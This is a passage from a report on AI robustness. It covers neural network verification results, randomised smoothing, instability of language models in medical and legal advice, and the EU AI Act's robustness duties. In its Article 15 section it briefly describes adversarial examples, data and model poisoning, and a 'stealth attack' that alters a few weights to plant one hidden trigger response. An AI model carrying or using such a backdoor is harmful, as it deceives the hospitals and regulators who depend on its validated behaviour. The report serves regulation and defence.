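| If they are far apart in height and the last advice was "weak left", the advice is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | False for the 1 network checked | 11 hours |

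The last failure was a real fault in the network, whose advice differed from the original table's on an input that the solver produced. The developers planned to retrain it. The 35 failures of the second property turned out to be acceptable, and the fault was in the property itself. The networks tend to repeat their previous advice, so they may continue to recommend a turn when the other aircraft is far away.

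These proofs cover only the advice. Katz and colleagues left it to future work to show that an aircraft that follows the advice avoids a collision.

### The 2026 verification competition

Verifiers have become much faster since then. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that three tools solved all 186 ACAS Xu problems, including those on which Reluplex had timed out. Each problem had a limit of 116 seconds, and the winning tool solved many in about two seconds.

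The competition's main track had 3,373 problems, each with a network, a property and a time limit. The networks ranged from about 100 parameters to 138 million. The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, combines linear bound propagation with branch-and-bound on a graphics processor. It solved 3,164 problems, or 94%, but 1,182 of its answers were counterexamples (inputs that violate the property) rather than proofs of stability. Its results varied widely between networks.

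| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Counterexample | Not solved |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| VGG16 (photographs) | 138 million | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| TinyImageNet classifier | 3.6 million | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| CIFAR-100 classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 0 | 36 | 9 |

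VGG16, with 138 million parameters, was easier to verify than transformers with fewer than 80,000, so size alone is a poor guide to whether a proof is possible. The types of operations a network uses, its training and the size of the perturbation also matter. Some of the VGG16 problems changed only one pixel. No tool proved stability in any of the traffic sign problems, which allowed changes of 1 to 15 brightness levels.

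These counts are not failure rates for ordinary images, because the organisers of several benchmarks had removed images that were easy to verify. For the transformers, they had also removed images for which a search found a counterexample.

Verifiers can also be wrong. The competition counted 94 incorrect results for NeuralSAT, which came fourth, and one for α,β-CROWN. Another tool, Agate, had 955, but its developer attributes its invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. The true number of false proofs could be higher, because the judges detect one only if another tool produces a valid counterexample. On the transformers, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while the winner reported proofs for 123. ACT may have a better method for these networks, or some of its proofs may be false. The competition's results cannot show which, because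 the known counterexamples had already been filtered out.

A "proved" result does not always mean the same thing. SobolBox estimates the output range by sampling many inputs, and reports that a property holds if that range contains no violation. Its developer describes these results as unsound. NNV includes a method for larger networks that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. A regulator who receives a verification report therefore needs to know which method produced each result.

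An independent check would reduce the need to trust the tool. Counterexamples are easy to check, and some researchers are developing verifiers that also write out their proofs of stability so that a separate program can check each step. Ladner and colleagues make such proof checking a long-term goal for the competition. It would be particularly useful for tools such as Vibecheck, the second-place entry, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant. The judges found no incorrect answers from Vibecheck in the main track.

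### The accuracy of networks that allow proofs

Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a model classifies correctly and for which a verifier proves that the classification is stable under input changes up to a given size. Developers can raise it by training the network to keep the verifier's bounds narrow. The competition report gives results for networks trained this way, each tested on 10,000 images.

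| Images and size limit | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | No answer within 1,000 seconds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet (200 categories), 1/255 | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |

At 8/255, the certified network scores far lower on both measures than the most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison, which had an accuracy of 93.6% on ordinary images and 75.3% against a search. A manufacturer who insisted on proof would therefore have to accept many more errors on ordinary images. Part of the gap between the certified network's 35.5% and the other model's 75.3% may come from failures that the search missed.

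The wider network at 2/255 is slightly more accurate but has a lower certified accuracy, and the verifier timed out on it more than twice as often. The network's true robust accuracy could be from 60.3% to about 74.6%. Across the six networks in this test, the unanswered cases alone would take up about 35 days of computing time.

### Voting over noisy copies

Randomised smoothing provides a guarantee without analysing the network. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) add random noise to many copies of an image, run the network on each copy, and return the most common label. The guarantee applies to the label chosen by this vote. Unlike ordinary training with noise, smoothing also adds noise when the model is in use.

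Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise on each input value, and p the probability that a noisy copy gets the winning label. If p is above one half, no perturbation with a Euclidean length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the result of the vote. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve, so a p of 0.99 gives about 2.33.

The proof uses the worst possible network. Suppose that 99% of the noisy copies get label A. The image is easiest to attack if all the other copies lie beyond a flat boundary, which must then be 2.33σ from the image. Moving the image straight towards that boundary by less than 2.33σ still leaves more than half of the copies on A's side. No other arrangement with 99% of copies labelled A is easier to attack, so the result holds for networks of any size or design.

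With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is about 1.16. A single value could change from black to white, a perturbation of length 1, without changing the vote. But if the perturbation is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a photograph, each can change by only 1.16/√150,528 ≈ 0.003, or about three quarters of a brightness level. Under RobustBench's ImageNet limit, every value can change by four levels, so a perturbation can have a length of up to about 6.1.

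Cohen and colleagues reported these results on ImageNet, using the best noise level for each radius:

| Certified radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Researchers have since improved on these 2019 figures, but there is still a tradeoff between radius and accuracy. More noise allows a larger radius but hides more of the image. The figures come from only 500 images, so chance could move the 49% by about four points.

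Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the method estimates a lower limit from random samples. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image and accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate was wrong. Certifying each ImageNet image took 110 seconds on a graphics card of the time. Even if all 100,000 copies get the same label, the method can certify a radius of only about 3.8σ.

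A product could use fewer copies for its everyday predictions. With 100 copies, a prediction took 0.15 seconds, but the classifier gave no answer for 12% of the images because the vote was too close. An attacker can also alter an image to make the vote closer, so that the classifier fails to answer more often, even within the certified radius. For a medical device, that may only mean more work for a radiologist, but a car would need a safe way to respond when its classifier gives no answer.

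### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate applies only to the input that the verifier checked, and Bastounis, Gorban and colleagues' result on later inputs also holds for certified models. A certified accuracy of 66% is an estimate for similar images, and the next image may be one of the other 34%. One remedy is to calculate a certificate for each new input during use and refer uncertified cases to a person, although a certified answer can still be wrong.

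Realistic changes may also fall outside the proof. Rotating a photograph slightly can change pixels near an edge by far more than 8/255, and fog changes nearly all of them. A verifier can cover such changes only if someone first describes them mathematically. One competition benchmark did this for camera movements, and α,β-CROWN proved 93 of 100 problems. But the movements were tiny, such as a shift of 0.01 mm or a turn of 0.00025 degrees. Another benchmark used a second neural network to generate slanted versions of handwritten digits. The proofs cover every image that the second network can produce within a set range, but real handwriting may differ.

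The property itself can be wrong or too weak, as the second ACAS Xu property shows. In one object-detection benchmark, a property holds if at least one predicted box still has the right label. That would not be enough for a car that must also count the pedestrians ahead. The same benchmark replaced the main part of a standard detector with a much smaller network to make verification easier. A proof about a simplified network does not apply to the full one, so a regulator should check that the verified file is the one in the product.

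Finally, most proofs assume that the network computes exactly, but computers round their results. In standard double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, but 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. Two processors that add numbers in different orders can therefore disagree about an input very close to the boundary between two labels. The verifier also rounds, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on rounding errors do not guarantee soundness. Some tools account for rounding. PyRAT's developers, for example, say that its results remain sound under computer arithmetic on ordinary processors. A simpler precaution is to require a margin, such as proving that y is above 0.01 rather than just above zero.

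### Where proofs can help a regulator now

Proofs are most useful for small networks whose inputs have a physical meaning, because engineers can then state what the network must do over a range of conditions. ACAS Xu is one example. Another is a set of three networks that estimate the remaining life of a mechanical part from sensor readings, which the aircraft equipment maker Collins Aerospace supplied to the competition. The properties to be proved require the estimate to stay stable when some readings change by 5% to 40%, to move in the right direction as readings shift, and to stay within an expected range under given conditions. Seven tools solved all 62 problems, proving the property in 45 and finding a counterexample in 17. European aviation guidance already accepts such formal methods as evidence, and ISO/IEC 24029-2 describes how to use them on neural networks.

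For large image models, a regulator could ask for certified accuracy on a representative sample, at a perturbation size the manufacturer has justified for the device. The manufacturer's report should count unanswered cases as unproved. It should also include accuracy on unaltered images, since a manufacturer could otherwise raise certified accuracy by lowering accuracy on those images. But making a model easier to certify currently reduces its accuracy, so requiring a certificate for every image could make a diagnostic model less safe overall.

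Verification could also help with software updates. The 2026 competition introduced a format for properties that involve more than one network. In principle, a manufacturer could use it to prove that an updated model's output stays within a stated distance of the approved model's output for every input in a given range. For a small controller, such a proof could replace some of the testing after each update.

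## Instability in language models used for high-risk decisions

A language model reads text and writes a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Hospitals are trying out these models for answering patients' messages, and lawyers use them to analyse disputes. The stability of a language model is harder to test than that of an image classifier, because there is no agreed way to measure the size of a change to a sentence.

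Deleting "no" from "The patient has no chest pain" reverses its meaning. "She denies any pain in her chest" shares few words with the original but means the same to a doctor. Counting changed words would therefore rank the edit that reverses the meaning as smaller than the one that preserves it. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, and a tester can measure distances between those lists, but a point halfway between two tokens usually does not match any token. A gradient search therefore cannot move through real sentences in tiny steps, and a certified radius around one sentence may contain no other sentence.

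Testers draw up a list of permitted changes, and someone has to judge whether each change preserves the meaning. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) accepts a change if the correct answer stays the same and the question still contains everything needed to reach it. A language model checked samples of the altered questions, and three experts checked the riskiest kinds. The experts found that all the crucial information remained in 99.8% of the cases they judged. This criterion suits exam questions, which have an answer key, but it is harder to apply to a patient's message, where a doctor may learn something from a change of tone.

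### Different answers to the same question

A language model can also give different answers to the same question. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, 2025) tested three models on 500 disputes from US federal appeals courts, asking which party should win. Each model was asked each question 20 times in identical words, with the settings that should make answers most repeatable. Claude 3.5 gave conflicting answers on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%.

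The questions came from hard cases, chosen because the judges had disagreed, and a question counted as unstable if even one of 20 answers differed from the rest. The models are also old. A legal expert who reviewed pairs of conflicting answers found no unsound analysis, only different weight given to the same arguments. Two people with identical cases could still get opposite results.

One cause of this variation is deliberate. At each step the model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature 0, the software always takes the most probable token. Developers can also fix the seed, the starting number for the random draws, so that the draws repeat.

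The other cause is rounding, which makes a computer's sums depend on the order of addition. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) points out that setting a seed does not control this. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains that the order changes because a server processes requests from several users together, in a batch, and its software chooses the order partly by the size of the batch. A reply can therefore depend on how busy the server is.

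Usually the difference is too small to matter, but it can change which of two almost equally probable tokens the model picks, and that choice affects everything the model writes afterwards. Thinking Machines Lab gave a model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different replies. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave his birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers fixed the order of additions, all 1,000 replies were the same. In a separate speed test, the fix increased the time for 1,000 requests from 26 seconds to 42.

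A model's answers can also vary with the hardware it runs on. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, number of processors and batch size. One small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the 12 combinations. That test has only 30 questions, so each answer is worth over 3 points. On a set of 500 problems, the standard deviation was 1 point. More precise arithmetic nearly removed the variation. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing remedies are still slow and do not fully work across different processors.

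A test of sensitivity to wording has to control for this run-to-run variation. Suppose a model recommends a clinic visit in 90% of runs on the same message. Any two runs then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1), so a tester who ran the original message once and a reworded one once would see the advice change that often even if the wording had no effect. The tester should first run the original several times and measure how often the answers differ.

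Making the arithmetic repeatable also lets testers reproduce a model's answers, but it does not make the model's judgement more stable. If the model gives one party only a slightly higher probability than the other, it will then name that party every time, but a small change in wording may still reverse the answer.

### Medical advice that depends on writing style

In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) controlled for run-to-run variation in this way. They tested GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and a medical model, Palmyra-Med, on 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit. They altered each message in nine ways that should not affect treatment and ran every version three times. They checked whether each reply told the patient to manage at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. For six of the nine alterations, the table shows how many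 percentage points more often the advice changed than it did between repeated runs of the original message.

| Change to the message | Manage at home | See a clinician | Test or other resource |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Colourful, dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 6.9 |
| Uncertain, anxious language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| Patient's gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 0.9 |
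| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

Altering the patients' messages did not change the models' overall accuracy, but it made their errors more dangerous. Averaged over the nine alterations, the rate at which models wrongly switched to telling a patient to stay at home rose by 4.1 percentage points. Extra spaces in the messages led to about 7% more errors for women than for men.

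A language model wrote the colourful and uncertain versions, and the colourful ones were 10% to 15% longer than the originals. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) also found that style affects models more than people, but warns that such rewriting may obscure clinically relevant details. Some of the changed advice may therefore have been reasonable. Lost detail does not explain the effect of extra spaces and capital letters, because a simple program inserted them without changing the words.

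*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, compared five models with ten physicians. It collected 7,356 judgements from the physicians and took each model's majority answer from three runs. On the original messages, GPT-4o agreed with the physicians' majority view 91.7% of the time, slightly more often than individual physicians did (90.5%). Its accuracy fell by 10 percentage points when the messages contained colourful language.

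The researchers then kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority advice was the same before and after the change. Across four kinds of change, accuracy still fell by an average of 14.2 points for DeepSeek-R1-32B, 13.0 for Qwen2.5-32B, and about 3.5 each for GPT-4o and Llama-3.3-70B. MedGemma-27B, the least accurate model on the original messages, lost only 1.3 points. The physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, but selecting cases for their consistency favored them, so the models' losses are more useful than the comparison. *Sense and Sensitivity* also notes that unchanged advice does not prove that two messages are clinically equivalent.

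Altered messages led models to recommend less care in the 2025 study, but often led them to recommend more unnecessary care in the 2026 study. Because the errors went in opposite directions, a hospital can't correct for them by making a model more cautious overall. It has to test its own model on messages like those its patients write.

Results from medicine may not carry over to hiring or lending. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that sensitivity depends on the combination of model, questions and type of prompt change, and that answers to subjective questions were less stable than answers to objective ones. Whether a job applicant would be a good colleague is closer to a subjective question.

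### What average accuracy hides

Suppose a tester words each of 1,000 cases in five ways, and a model answers 90% of the 5,000 versions correctly. The number of cases affected depends on how the 500 wrong answers are distributed across the cases.

| Where the 500 errors fall | Average accuracy | Cases with at least one wrong answer | Share of variance from wording |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| On the same 100 cases every time | 90% | 100 | 0% |
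| At random | 90% | about 410 | 80% |
| On 500 different cases | 90% | 500 | 89% |

If a model answers correctly 90% of the time and its errors are random, the chance that it answers all five phrasings of a question correctly is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so 41% of cases have at least one error. Average accuracy alone cannot distinguish a model that reliably fails on 100 cases from one that might fail on any of 500, depending on how the question is phrased.

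The last column uses a measure from Romanou and colleagues. Score each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The variance of all the scores then splits into two parts:

total variance = variance between cases + average variance within a case

The second part comes from the wording. In the table, the total variance is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09. In the bottom row, half the cases have one wrong answer in five, so each of those cases has a variance of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The average over all 1,000 cases is 0.08, which is 89% of the total.

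Romanou and colleagues found that wording accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open-weight models they tested, and for more than a quarter in GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. They ran each wording only once, so these figures include run-to-run variation and are upper limits. The share of variance can be high even for a model that makes very few errors, if those errors depend on wording. This can mislead a regulator, so the number of affected cases is easier to interpret.

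Real errors seem to fall between the first two rows of the table. In *Flaw or Artifact*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) gave models the same questions with 12 different sets of instructions. On a set of school science questions, Gemma 2 averaged 90% accuracy, and its score hardly changed between sets of instructions. Human markers checked 50 of those questions and found that the model answered seven (14%) correctly with some instructions and incorrectly with others. If errors had fallen at random, about 72% of questions would have had at least one wrong answer. Across six benchmarks, each tested with one model, 27% of the questions had mixed results.

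A test report should include the share of cases that the model gets right under every tested wording, which is the counterpart of robust accuracy for images. A draft ISO standard also includes tests that compare outputs across altered inputs. Testers have to fix the number of wordings in advance, because more wordings expose more failures. If a model gave wrong answers at random 10% of the time, it would fail at least once in 41% of cases with five wordings and in 88% with 20.

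### Whether benchmarks could approve unsafe systems

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with known answers. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, argue that regulators cannot rely on benchmark scores, because a model that passes with the official wording may behave differently with the wordings people actually use. They cite work by Stanovsky and colleagues in which minor changes of syntax made leading models switch between refusing and answering harmful requests in 5% to 20% of cases. Stanovsky and colleagues concluded that approval based on benchmarks would "falsely certify unsafe systems". (Deliberate attempts to get round a model's safeguards are a separate problem.)

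Whether altered wording would turn a pass into a fail depends on how far above the pass mark the model scores. If the pass mark is 90% and altered wording lowers the score by 6 points, a model that scores 91% on the official questions should have failed, but one that scores 99% would still pass. Romanou and colleagues measured such losses on six multiple-choice benchmarks. The table gives the drop in percentage points under the most damaging change of each kind, averaged over the benchmarks.

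| Model | Typing errors, spacing and similar | Symbols or blank lines around the question | Paraphrase |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen3 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrasing the questions did little harm to most models' performance, but GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions clearer. Real users' rewordings could be harder to follow.

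Hua and colleagues reply that much of the reported sensitivity comes from bad marking. A program that checks for the letter B may mark a correct answer wrong because the model wrote out the option in words. With rigid marking, Gemma 2's accuracy on the science questions ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the instructions, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When a language model judged whether the answers were right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. This is a good reason to distrust older figures, but bad marking doesn't explain the medical results, where the advice itself changed.

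Evidence is mixed on whether newer and larger models are more stable. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) found that sensitivity fell as models in the same series grew, and that adding even one worked example to the prompt reduced it substantially. The review *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) argues that scale does not remove the problem, though one of its most striking figures, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from the much older Llama 2. For questions about images, *Unexplored flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) reports that the larger Qwen2.5-VL model varied less than the smaller one (2.6 points against 7.1), but the larger Gemma 3 varied more (5.9 against 3.9). Models in the GPT-5.2 family still varied substantially.

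In tests by Romanou and colleagues, step-by-step reasoning helped only a little, cutting Claude Opus 4.5's average loss from 2.8 points to 2.4. The newest models may do better, but Rabanser and colleagues saw only slight gains in agents' reliability up to mid-2026. Agents also pose a legal difficulty. In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the EU AI Act's terms for performance, including robustness, a poor fit for agents. The Act also has separate rules for the general-purpose models on which many agents run.

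Developers can also choose their instructions more carefully. *Beyond Prompt Engineering* (2026) compared 132,000 variations and found that prompts with higher average scores were also more stable. This helps only with the developer's part of the prompt, since the patient writes the message. Levy and Perl therefore want the range of permitted variation set publicly before testing, with input from regulators and developers.

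Averaging scores over many prompts gives a fairer comparison between models, but it doesn't help a person whose wording produces a wrong answer. A product could instead reword each message five times and return the majority answer. If each answer independently had a 10% chance of being wrong, the majority would be right 99.1% of the time. If the model failed on the same cases under every wording, accuracy would stay at 90%. A manufacturer who relies on such a vote should therefore test the complete product, including the software that rewords the messages.

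## What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's main rules on whether a product with an unstable model may be sold are in the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. Its robustness requirements apply only to high-risk AI systems. Nolte and colleagues explain that a system can be high-risk because it is a product under certain EU product laws, such as the one on medical devices, or a safety component of such a product. It can also be high-risk because it poses a significant risk of harm in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement. Providers, the Act's term for the companies that develop these systems or sell them under their own name, must meet the requirements from 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and from 2 August 2028 for products and their safety components.

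### Article 15, paragraph by paragraph

The first of the five paragraphs on the European Commission's *Article 15* page requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and to perform consistently in all three throughout its lifecycle. The paragraph specifies no number or test.

The Act does not define "consistently" either. Nolte and colleagues suggest that low variance in accuracy or robustness over time could count as consistent performance, though some variation is unavoidable. Low variance cannot be enough by itself, because a model with a robust accuracy of 3% every month would also meet that test. They also find "lifecycle" unclear, since it could begin with the design or only when the system goes into use. On either reading, the duty continues after the sale, so a provider who updates a model has to make sure the new version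 still complies.

Paragraph 2 requires the Commission to "encourage, as appropriate," the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, in cooperation with bodies such as measurement (metrology) institutes. It sets no deadline and places no duty on providers.

Paragraph 3 requires the provider to declare the system's accuracy, and the metrics used to measure it, in the instructions for use. The provider of an unstable model that is 99% accurate can comply by declaring that figure, without mentioning the instability. Article 13, which covers the instructions in more detail, partly addresses this omission because it also requires the provider to state the levels of robustness and cybersecurity against which it tested the system.

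The provider chooses the accuracy metric, and that choice also affects the robustness figure, because researchers often measure robustness as the accuracy a model loses on altered inputs. Suppose 50 of 1,000 scans show a tumour and a classifier gets all 1,000 right. If small perturbations make it miss 25 of the tumours, its accuracy falls only from 100% to 97.5%, but the share of tumours it finds drops from 100% to 50%. Nolte and colleagues call for research into "robustness hacking", by analogy with the practice of picking metrics that make a model look fair.

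Paragraph 4 requires the system to be "as resilient as possible" against errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, especially those that arise when it interacts with people or other systems. The provider may use backups or fail-safe plans, such as a second classifier that sends a scan to a radiologist whenever it disagrees with the first. But a second network trained on similar data is a weak backup against perturbations chosen to fool the first, because they often fool the second too.

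The same paragraph requires providers to deal with feedback loops in systems that keep learning after the sale. For example, if doctors order follow-up scans only for patients whom the model flags, the model gets no data on the patients it missed. Nolte and colleagues point out that feedback can also affect a model with fixed weights, because its outputs can change the population it is used on. Paragraph 4 does not mention this case, but they argue that a provider may still have to address it under paragraph 1, since it can reduce accuracy.

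Paragraph 5 requires a system to be resilient against "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change its use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against tampering with training data (data poisoning) or pre-trained components (model poisoning), adversarial examples, and attacks on confidentiality. The list also includes "model flaws", a term that Nolte and colleagues say has no established meaning in machine learning.

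Tampering with a model can be very hard to detect. Bastounis and colleagues describe a "stealth attack", in which an untrustworthy software team alters a few of a model's weights before delivering it. The model performs as before on a large validation set but gives the attacker's chosen answer for one particular input. A hospital that repeated its acceptance tests on such a model would probably find nothing wrong.

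### The state of the art and the risk that remains

An assessor needs a point of comparison to judge whether a system's robustness is appropriate. According to the European Commission's *Article 8* page, compliance takes account of the system's intended purpose and "the generally acknowledged state of the art". A provider whose classifier is far less stable than comparable products would therefore have to explain why. But if every classifier on the market is unstable, a new one can be just as unstable and still match the state of the art.

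Article 9 adds a requirement that does not depend on what competitors achieve. The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a risk management system that the provider runs for as long as the product exists. The provider identifies the known and reasonably foreseeable risks and estimates how serious they are in normal use and under foreseeable misuse. It must then remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot eliminate, and inform users, with training where appropriate. The residual risk from each hazard, and from the system as a whole, must be one that "is judged to be acceptable". The Article does not specify who judges this, but in practice the provider does so first, and an assessor or authority can disagree later.

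Article 9 also requires testing before sale, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the intended purpose. A probabilistic threshold is easy to write for random noise. For example, at most one in 10,000 noisy copies of a scan may get a different label. Attackers do not choose perturbations at random, so a threshold for them is harder to write, but a provider can count scans instead of perturbations. The threshold could require that a specified search method find no label-changing perturbation of up to two brightness levels for at least 90% of a representative sample of correctly labelled scans. Each scan still gets a worst-case test, and the probability refers to the choice of scan.

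Article 15 asks for an "appropriate" level of robustness in paragraph 1 but for systems "as resilient as possible" in paragraph 4, which Nolte and colleagues consider a contradiction. They treat the first as a general principle and the second as its specific meaning for robustness, so the appropriate level is the highest possible. Taken literally, this would oblige a provider to sell the most stable model it could build. Since robust models tend to be less accurate on unaltered images, a hospital could end up with more wrong diagnoses on ordinary scans. However, Article 9 asks for "an appropriate balance" between the requirements, and Nolte and colleagues include this balance in their reading. "As resilient as possible" then means as resilient as the provider can make the system without giving up too much accuracy. The Act does not specify how much accuracy a provider may give up.

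### One unstable scan classifier

Nolte and colleagues match the paragraphs of Article 15 to branches of research. Paragraph 4 covers unintended causes of failure, which researchers study as noise and distribution shift. Paragraph 5 covers deliberate causes, such as adversarial examples. The Act calls resistance to unintended causes "robustness" and resistance to deliberate ones "cybersecurity".

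Suppose a hospital uses software to sort chest X-rays into "urgent" and "routine". One image shows a collapsed lung, and the software correctly marks it urgent. After a change to the image too faint for a radiologist to see, the software marks it routine. The legal basis depends on what caused the change, even though the patient waits just as long in either case.

| Cause | Provision | Most useful evidence |
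|---|---|---|
| Noise in the X-ray detector | Article 15(4) | How often realistic noise changes the label |
| A new X-ray machine | Article 15(4), and consistency under 15(1) | Accuracy on images from the new machine |
| An intruder who edits the stored image | Article 15(5), adversarial examples | A worst-case search |
| A supplier's pre-trained network that someone tampered with | Article 15(5), model poisoning | Records of where the network came from and who changed it |

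Paragraph 5 requires only that systems be "resilient", without adding "as possible". Nolte and colleagues infer that the duty in paragraph 4, which concerns accidents, is slightly stricter, perhaps because a provider has more control over faults in its own product than over attackers. But random noise exposes far fewer failures than a deliberate search for them does. Noise almost never changes the X-ray software's labels, so the software could meet the stricter duty in paragraph 4 and still fail the more lenient one in paragraph 5.

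A hospital that discovers the wrong label may be unable to tell whether noise or an intruder caused it. An authority can still act, because the provider has a duty to guard against both and the authority can test the software for both weaknesses. No one has to wait for an attack, because a published perturbation that flips the label is already evidence of poor resilience. Once a researcher has published one, the provider can hardly call the risk unknown.

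Some cases fit neither paragraph well. A clinic employee who alters images to claim more money from an insurer acts deliberately, so paragraph 4 fits poorly, but the employee may not be an "unauthorised third party" under paragraph 5. The duty in Article 9 to consider foreseeable misuse probably covers this case better.

The division between accidents and attacks also conflicts with other EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines cybersecurity broadly enough to include accidental causes, and a certificate issued under it can show compliance with the cybersecurity part of the AI Act's Article 15. Nolte and colleagues warn that the mismatch may cause confusion. A 2026 amendment adds a similar route for products that meet the requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act. An assessor given either kind of document should check that it covers adversarial examples, since a product can have strong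 passwords and encryption and still contain an unstable classifier.

Finally, because the duties in Article 15 apply to whole systems rather than models, Nolte and colleagues read the Article as requiring a separate assessment of each component and then a combined result for the system. For the X-ray software, the components might include the detector, the program that compresses the images, the classifier and the screen that shows the label to a doctor. Combining the results is difficult because the components affect one another. For example, compression might remove a faint perturbation before it reaches the classifier, or add errors of its own.

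### Whether the law asks for the impossible

Bastounis and colleagues argue that "generically-worded, unquantified" regulations on AI reliability must take account of inevitability results, which are theorems showing that, for certain classifiers and data, there are always small input changes that alter the label. If such changes exist for almost every image, a law that requires resilience without stating a perturbation size or a pass rate may be impossible to satisfy.

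The sentence they quote from the Act comes from amendments that the European Parliament adopted in June 2023. The final wording is almost the same, so this does not affect their argument. But they do not discuss the next sentence in the final text, which requires security measures to be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks".

Nolte and colleagues read that sentence as an acknowledgement that complex models cannot resist every attack, because nobody can foresee all attacks and attackers adapt to each defence. Article 9 likewise allows some risk to remain. On this reading, a provider whose classifier has adversarial examples has not necessarily broken the law, but it must show that the remaining risk is acceptable, perhaps because the images never leave a secure network and a radiologist looks at every one within the hour.

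The reply deals with the charge of impossibility, but it could also leave the law empty. If every provider can call its own remaining risk acceptable, an authority has nothing to enforce. Suppose that an authority runs a worst-case search on the X-ray software and finds that invisible changes alter the label on 90% of the images. Without deciding how much stability is enough, it could still establish a breach in several ways:

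- The provider never analysed the risk of adversarial examples, although Article 15 names them.
- It set its thresholds after seeing the results, or set none.
- It missed its own threshold and sold the product anyway.
- The instructions claim more robustness than the tests showed.
- It left out a feasible measure that would have reduced the risk at little cost to accuracy.

A careful provider could avoid all of these and still sell an unstable product. It might set a threshold of 10% in advance, meet it exactly, publish the figure and argue that attacks on hospitals' image files are rare. The authority would then have to show that 10% was inappropriate for software that sorts emergency patients, or that the remaining risk was unacceptable. It might well succeed, but the case would depend on expert opinion, and another authority could decide differently about the same product. *Risk, Reasonableness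 and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes conceptual tests for what counts as appropriate and state-of-the-art protection, with controls proportionate to the risk. These tests can help organise the argument, but someone still has to decide which threshold is appropriate.

Authorities can therefore enforce much of the Act, mostly the parts about how the provider assessed and reported the risk. The objection is correct only in its use of the word "unquantified".

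The inevitability results would give providers a weak defence under Article 9. The Article covers only risks that a provider can reasonably mitigate or eliminate through design, development or adequate technical information, and a provider might argue that no design eliminates adversarial examples. But mitigation is enough to bring a risk within the Article, and a provider can train the model against perturbations, refer doubtful images to a doctor or warn the hospital to protect its files. The theorems also rest on assumptions that a particular product may not meet. If anything, they weaken the provider's position, because they make it hard to claim that the weakness was unforeseeable.

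### Who checks

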